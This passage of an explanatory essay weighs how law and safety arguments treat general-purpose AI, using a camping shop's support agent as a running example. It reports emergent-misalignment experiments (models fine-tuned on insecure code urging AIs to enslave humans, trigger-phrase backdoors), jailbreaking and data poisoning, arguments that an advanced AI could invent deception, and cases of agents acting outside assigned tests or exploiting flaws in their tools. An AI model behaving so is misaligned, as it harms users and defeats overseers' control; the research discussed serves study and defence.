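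Under these rules, a few lines of text can add more legal duties than a large amount of further training. The shop could fine-tune its model for a year to give better advice on tents and take on hardly any new duties, while the new prompt for job applicants would trigger the strictest rules the Act applies to any system it allows.

Fernhill could even become the provider of the model without changing its weights. This would happen if the developer had first supplied the model to the shop in Britain and clearly excluded its use in the EU, but Fernhill offered the agent in the EU anyway.

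### Should the law regulate models or uses?

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI by how developers build it. The model learns by self-supervision, with no task-specific training beyond what self-supervision requires. A business can fine-tune such a model without knowing how the developer built it, while a task-specific system usually has to be rebuilt for a new task. Wang and colleagues therefore think a model is still general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it for a single task, such as predicting whether borrowers will repay their loans.

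This approach classifies a model by its history, which is easier to establish than what the model can competently do, the Commission's test. But if a company retrained a model until it lost its abilities outside one domain, the model would still count as general-purpose because of what it used to be, which is an odd result. Wang and colleagues may allow for exceptions, since they say only that most later training doesn't change a model's fundamental nature.

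Wang and colleagues accept that general-purpose models are different but think this makes them poor targets for regulation. Systems that screen job applicants, tenants and borrowers all help somebody make a decision, so one set of rules about fairness and explanation can cover them. A general model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and fix code, which raise different concerns, such as age-appropriate content, confidentiality and security flaws. The only features all these uses share are technical, such as the model's size and compute, so Wang and colleagues expect rules for models to be broad but shallow.

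They argue that testing the model alone doesn't solve this, because its performance depends on prompts, further training and the people who use it. They criticise SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, for requiring developers to assess before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Developers would have had to make that assessment before anybody knew how businesses would use the model.

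Compute thresholds can also include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues mention climate models, which need a lot of compute, and misinformation bots, which might need little. The EU's indicator mostly avoids the first problem because it covers only models that generate language, images or video. It can still miss dangerous models that need little compute, although the Commission can count a small model as general-purpose if it is broad enough.

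Companies may also change their methods to escape a technical definition. EU rules on genetically modified crops targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky.

Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, also opposes separate rules for general-purpose models. Park would regulate a model's learning and its deployment for specific tasks as two phases, with the rules for deployment depending on the task. Systems that allocate opportunities would have to be fair and explainable, while those that generate content would have to avoid infringement and misuse. The shop's agent would presumably move from the second group to the first when it started screening applicants, and nobody would have to decide whether it was general.

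There is also a good case for duties on the model's developer. Fernhill can check whether its agent gives customers the right returns period, but it can't find out what text the developer trained the model on or how the model behaved in safety tests. If every business using the model had to investigate these questions, thousands would repeat the same work, and most would do it badly.

Some harms also come from uses that no business chose. If somebody gets a chat assistant to help make a pathogen, a law that regulates hiring, lending and medicine separately may have no rule for it until the damage is done. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They point out that a few developers control access to the most important models, and that technical rules let regulators act before a harmful system exists. They would allow such rules if regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe and plausibly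 due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms.

Those conditions suggest that the answer depends on the harm. Whether Fernhill's hiring tool treats older applicants fairly depends on the job, the applicants and what the shop does with the scores, so nobody can tell from the model alone. Whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen depends much less on the shop using it.

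The European Union combined several of these ideas in its new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, which applies from December 2026. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such images, or if its capabilities make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include filters, careful prompts and training the model to refuse. So a general image generator can be legal even though the model inside it could make such pictures, as long as the safeguards work. The rule depends on a system's purpose, ability and behaviour, but applying it doesn't require deciding which of them makes the system general.

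### Compute in state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on compute than on its definition of generality. It defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. "Designed" concerns purpose, while "adaptable" comes close to the second criterion, that prompts can adapt a model to many domains. But the law covers only foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, which is 1,000 times the EU's indicator for a general-purpose model. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

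At that scale, the generality condition probably excludes very little. It could matter for a company that used that much compute to train a model only for weather or protein structures. For nearly everyone else, the compute and revenue thresholds determine who is covered.

New York's RAISE Act originally didn't require a model to be general. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as models trained on the outputs of such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. A Go program that met these thresholds could have qualified. Wang and colleagues point out a mismatch in the Assembly's version of the bill, which defined AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly aimed at generative AI. The governor signed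 the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

Both states chose thresholds that a company can check against its own records. The camping shop doesn't meet any of them, and neither would a business that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft took the opposite approach and made commercial rights depend on a definition of AGI that nobody could check. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, it got commercial rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI.

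OpenAI's board was supposed to judge AGI by the definition in the company's charter, but most of the definition's wording was open to dispute. Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's best models if a model that needed a specialist's instructions for each job counted as outperforming humans, but it would keep its access and its share of the revenue if the charter's words "highly autonomous" ruled that model out. OpenAI would have had a large financial interest in its own board's decision.

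The leaked test, based on how much money a system brought in, would have been easier to verify, but it has little to do with generality.

In October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement that took the final decision away from the board. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran until 2032 and covered models developed after AGI. But the panel's decision affected other terms, including how long OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft, so someone would still have had to define AGI.

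In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the remaining contract terms that depended on AGI. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of its technological progress. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. On the published terms, neither the payments nor the licence depends on whether OpenAI has reached AGI, so Microsoft had no contractual reason to dispute Greg Brockman's statement in September 2026 that he believed it had.

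## What follows for the safety of advanced AI?

Microsoft and OpenAI could take AGI out of their contract, but people who argue about the dangers of advanced AI can't avoid the subject so easily, because many of their arguments are specifically about general systems. Suppose every AI product were as restricted as the camping shop's agent. If generality depends on behaviour, no general AI would exist, and warnings about it would concern something nobody had built yet. If it is enough that prompts can adapt the underlying model to many domains, every one of those products would run on a general AI.

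Both descriptions would be accurate, so it is more useful to ask which of them a particular danger depends on.

### Trained for each task, or able to generalise

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways a system can become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task separately. Ngo compared this with electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a separate design for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can take on a new task with little or no training for it, because it generalises from earlier experience. His examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could then do many other language tasks.

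Developers of a task-based system can list what it can do, because they trained it on each task. Nobody can do this for a system that generalises, so it may have dangerous abilities that its developers never looked for.

Ngo also thought that an AI can't learn some of the most important work by practicing it directly. Training an AI to run a large company by trial and error would mean waiting months or years to see whether a decision was good, and there aren't enough companies to supply the examples. An AI that did this job well would probably have learned most of what it needed from other tasks.

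The model behind the camping shop's agent fits the generalising approach, even though the shop uses it for one job, because Ngo's distinction is about where an ability comes from. The model learned how to calm an angry customer from text on almost every subject. The consultancy that pays a specialist to write a Skill for each kind of work is closer to the task-based approach, at least for jobs that the model can't do without the Skill.

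### General ability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected general ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each doing bounded tasks. One service would develop new ones. The collection could eventually do anything people asked for, although no single system in it would have to be general. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, at the effective altruism conference EA Global, he said that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in AGI. He thought the debate about superintelligence had wrongly assumed a single agent pursuing its own goals.

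Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, produces another text and stops. Knowledge of psychology, history or geophysics would improve its translations, and he saw no danger in giving it as much of that knowledge as possible. If developers optimised it for both quality and efficiency, it would use all its computation to apply that knowledge to the given text. Gathering resources or resisting shutdown, which many people fear from a superintelligent agent, would interfere with translating.

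The shop's agent resembles Drexler's translator, in that both have broad knowledge and a narrow job. But his report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Today one model provides many services, so the prompt, the filters and the tool permissions set the limits of each one.

That weakens part of Drexler's case. He argued that agents with open-ended goals would offer little that a set of services couldn't, so people would have little reason to build them. Now that a general model exists, turning it into an agent mostly takes a harness and some tools, and many companies have found reasons to do it. His other claim, that great knowledge doesn't by itself make a system pursue long-term plans, has held up better. It concerns how people set systems up and doesn't assume that the model inside is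 narrow.

After several discussions with Drexler, Ngo remained sceptical of many of the proposal's conclusions, as he wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). In 2020 he still doubted that developers could reach superhuman performance on complex work by training for one task after another. Drexler didn't claim that a world of services would be safe. He warned that services could help bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he accepted that people would want some systems that plan and act in the world.

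### Is general intelligence a threshold?

Drexler's proposal assumes that people can have very strong AI abilities in separate pieces. Thane Ruthenis denies this in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). Ruthenis thinks that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, and that systems with it work differently from systems without it.

Ruthenis models this on Turing completeness. A machine that meets a certain minimum can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while one that falls just short can't, however fast it is. He thinks human minds have passed a similar threshold. People can form a new concept for nearly anything, such as a market for a crowd of traders or a strategy for a series of chess moves, and then reason with the concept instead of the details.

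Ruthenis thought the language models of 2023 probably hadn't crossed the threshold of general intelligence. If someone tells a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. Ruthenis thought the model was filling in a blank in a method it already had, and he suspected that models do everything this way, with an enormous stock of methods. If he's right, people can prompt a model to work in hundreds of domains without its being generally intelligent, so adaptability through prompts isn't enough.

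Ruthenis argues that a system able to invent a new field of mathematics must be able to handle unfamiliar concepts and work towards a goal, and that the same abilities would let it invent deception. Developers could remove its existing ways of deceiving people, but it could work out new ones. He compares an AI that is a brilliant engineer but can't scheme to one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If he is right, developers can't confine an advanced AI to a safe domain.

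Ruthenis also imagines an AGI that keeps trying to write itself a module for flawless programming, and a second AGI that deletes the module every time. He grants that the pair is less general than the first AGI alone, but says that the first has lost none of its intelligence. This raises the same dispute about masked abilities, but here the system whose abilities are masked is much more dangerous.

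Ngo defended the opposite view in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that memorising and general intelligence lie on a spectrum, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them more abstractly. Yudkowsky, whose views Ruthenis largely shares, didn't treat all hard intellectual work as equally dangerous. He could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ended, but he was much more worried about one that designed microscopic machinery.

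A comment on Ruthenis's essay uses his analogy to Turing completeness against him. Some extremely simple machines are Turing complete, so if intelligence has a threshold, AI may have crossed it long ago without anything dramatic happening. In that case, researchers could learn about advanced systems by experimenting on existing ones.

It is hard to say what evidence would settle this. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games without instructions looks like evidence against the idea that language models only fill in blanks. But Ruthenis had already said that success at a new game wouldn't prove much, since the game might be similar to others in the training data. He would accept the invention of a new field of science as proof, but he thought an AI that could do that would already be too powerful to stop. His view is consistent, but it is nearly impossible for outsiders to test before an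 AI reaches that point.

The threshold view explains why someone might discount every reassuring experiment on current models. But if generality comes in degrees, restrictions and tests can also help to varying degrees, and what developers learn from this year's support agents at least partly applies to next year's. Progress so far, including Astra's mixed results, fits the second view better, but it isn't decisive because Ruthenis also expects uneven progress before the threshold.

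### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments can test a smaller claim, that changing a model's behaviour in one domain does not change its behaviour in others. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) reported an exception in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming and used another model to judge the answers.

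The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, and sometimes gave dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored. The rates below are for eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On a longer list that they had fixed in advance, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

| Training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
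| Code with undisclosed security flaws | About 20% |
| The same code, but the user asks for insecure examples to use in a class | Almost none |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when the request contains a trigger phrase | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't cause the change, so narrow training alone wasn't enough. Flawed code alone wasn't enough either, because the model behaved normally when the user in the training examples had a good reason to want it. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned something like a general readiness to harm the user, and writing flawed code was only one way to show it.

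In an extended version published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples brought an affected model back to normal, so the damage is easy to repair once someone notices it. All these rates are for written answers to unusual questions, so they are weaker evidence about what an agent with real tools would do.

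The experiments give a business two reasons not to assume that a role confines its model to one domain. The first is that training in one domain might affect the model's behavior in others. Suppose the camping shop fine-tunes its model on old conversations, and in many of them staff misled customers about refunds. Although the conversations are all about tents, the model might also change how it behaves on other subjects. AlphaGo couldn't go wrong in this way because it has no other domains, so a version trained to lose on purpose would just be bad at Go.

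A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a bad prompt from the shop can't corrupt the software firm's reviewer. But a prompt full of bad examples may still corrupt the model's answers while that prompt is in use. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025), Afonin, Andriyanov and colleagues put examples of narrowly harmful answers in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, and some models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

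Someone who tested that model without the trigger phrase would have found almost nothing wrong with it. A role could hide a problem in the same way, so good behavior in customer support is only weak evidence of how the same weights would behave in other roles.

### The case for keeping AI narrow

El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who define a general system as one that outsiders can ask to do many tasks, think developers should prefer specialised systems, partly for security. Larger models are harder to protect. One standard way to stop a model from revealing personal data is to add random noise to every parameter during training, so more parameters mean more noise. The main defence against people who plant malicious training data is to discard unusual examples, but the varied data that makes a model general contains so many of them that the malicious ones are hard to spot.

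They also connect prompting with jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The more text a model can take in, the more precisely people can adapt it to a job, but the more room an attacker has to steer it elsewhere. Making a model easier to adapt to new domains through prompts may therefore make it harder to restrict to one domain.

Engineers can also test a component that does one thing far more thoroughly than one that does everything. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint, which researchers have studied for decades and much of the world's software relies on. Engineers can also give each specialised component only the access it needs, which limits the damage if it fails.

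By their definition, the shop's agent is specialised, so the shop can limit its access and test it thoroughly on its small job. But the agent still has the weaknesses of a large model trained on mixed data, because it is built on one.

They complain that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones, as if a family doctor had more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye. The comparison is a little unfair, because a general model that a business deploys to screen job applicants falls under the same high-risk rules as a specialised one.

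Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, objects less to generality itself than to its combination with high autonomy and high intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes full AGI as the combination of all three, at or above the level of top human experts. A chess program may make moves nobody can foresee, but it will only play chess. With a general system, he argues, people can't predict even what kinds of things it will do, and this is most dangerous when the system is also very capable and acts on its own.

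He proposes hard caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, along with strict liability for any system that combines all three properties. Strict liability means that a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. In some cases, executives would also face criminal liability. A company could escape to ordinary liability, which requires some fault, if its system lacked one of the properties or if the company could guarantee that the property was manageable:

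| System | Property it lacks |
|---|---|
| A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High intelligence |
| A self-driving car | Generality |
| A highly capable general model that only answers questions | Autonomy |

Whether the shop's agent could use the second row depends on what Aguirre would accept as a guarantee. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says that a guarantee should consist of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. A system prompt doesn't provide such a guarantee, because the measured rates at which agents leave their roles vary too much for a shop to rely on them. A refund tool that can't pay out more than £100 comes much closer to one.

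Aguirre wants to keep some broad ability. Like Drexler, he suggests combining AI components with ordinary software in ways people can monitor, so that the whole system is general and capable but no component comes close to AGI. He calls the permitted systems Tool AI.

### What people would lose

General models make economic sense because thousands of businesses can share one. A camping shop couldn't afford to train its own model, but it can easily write a prompt for a shared one. A general model can also meet needs nobody foresaw, whereas with specialised systems somebody would first have to build a new one.

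El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply with David Ricardo's economic theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a large model can review 20 contracts or answer 200 customers, while a small one can review one contract or answer 100 customers. The large model is better at both jobs, but in the half hour it needs to answer 100 customers, it could review ten contracts. The small model would give up only one contract to answer them, so a business with limited computing power is better off leaving the customers to the small model. The argument is sound as long as the large model's time is scarce, but a business that can rent another copy at any time only has to compare the models' prices.

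The scientific case is that knowledge from one domain is useful in others. Drexler's translator needs to know geophysics, and GPT-4 with Medprompt beat models that Google had tuned for medicine. Models trained on all sorts of data have also kept improving as developers made them larger. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise the same objections about computing costs and unsafe data that they raise against the argument from Stein's paradox.

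Aguirre points to narrow systems that already outdo people at recognising speech or predicting scientific results. He thinks human scientists with such tools could achieve most of what people hope for from AGI, though he admits that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback. He says the delay is justified because humanity can build AGI later, once it knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" would still benefit. The exceptions are people who would die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have cured, and their number depends on the length of the wait, which nobody knows. His argument also assumes that governments could make every developer wait.

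The two sides disagree less about generality than it seems, because Aguirre would place looser limits on a highly capable general model that only answers questions. Most of the scientific benefits come from breadth and ability, so giving up autonomy might sacrifice less than giving up generality. But autonomy is easier for a customer to add than generality or ability. If a developer released a model that only answers questions, somebody would soon run it in a loop with access to a web browser and the means to make payments.

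### Ability, tendency and deployment

These arguments rely on different facts, and a test that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

| Concern or proposal | What matters about the model | What matters about the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the weights | Everything it can do without restrictions | Nothing, because the thief leaves it behind |
| A customer gets harmful advice from the shop's agent | Whether it can produce the advice | How well the prompt and filters hold |
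| Drexler's services | Whether it can get around its limits | The limits on tasks, tools and time |
| Ruthenis's threshold | Whether it has crossed the threshold | Very little |
| Emergent misalignment | The tendencies that training gave it | Whether the role and filters hide or block them |
| Aguirre's three properties | Generality and intelligence | Autonomy, and any guarantee that limits the rest |

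Emergent misalignment is hard to classify as a change in ability. Before Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it, GPT-4o could already have written a speech in favour of enslaving humanity for a novelist who asked. Fine-tuning made it more likely to produce such things when nobody had asked. A tester who measures only what a model can do would miss this change, and a tester who watches only what it does in its assigned role might miss it too.

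For the first row, promptable generality is the right thing to measure, but it understates the danger because a thief can also fine-tune the model. For ordinary mistakes in customer support, the model's behaviour in that role is what counts, and its knowledge of chemistry hardly matters if the filters work.

The hardest cases are those where a capable enough model could get around the limits on its deployment. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described cases from that year in which agents acted outside the bounded tests that companies had assigned them. The £100 cap on refunds protects the camping shop from a weak model, whatever its tendencies. If the model is good enough at finding software flaws, the cap protects the shop only until the model finds one in the refund tool and uses it.
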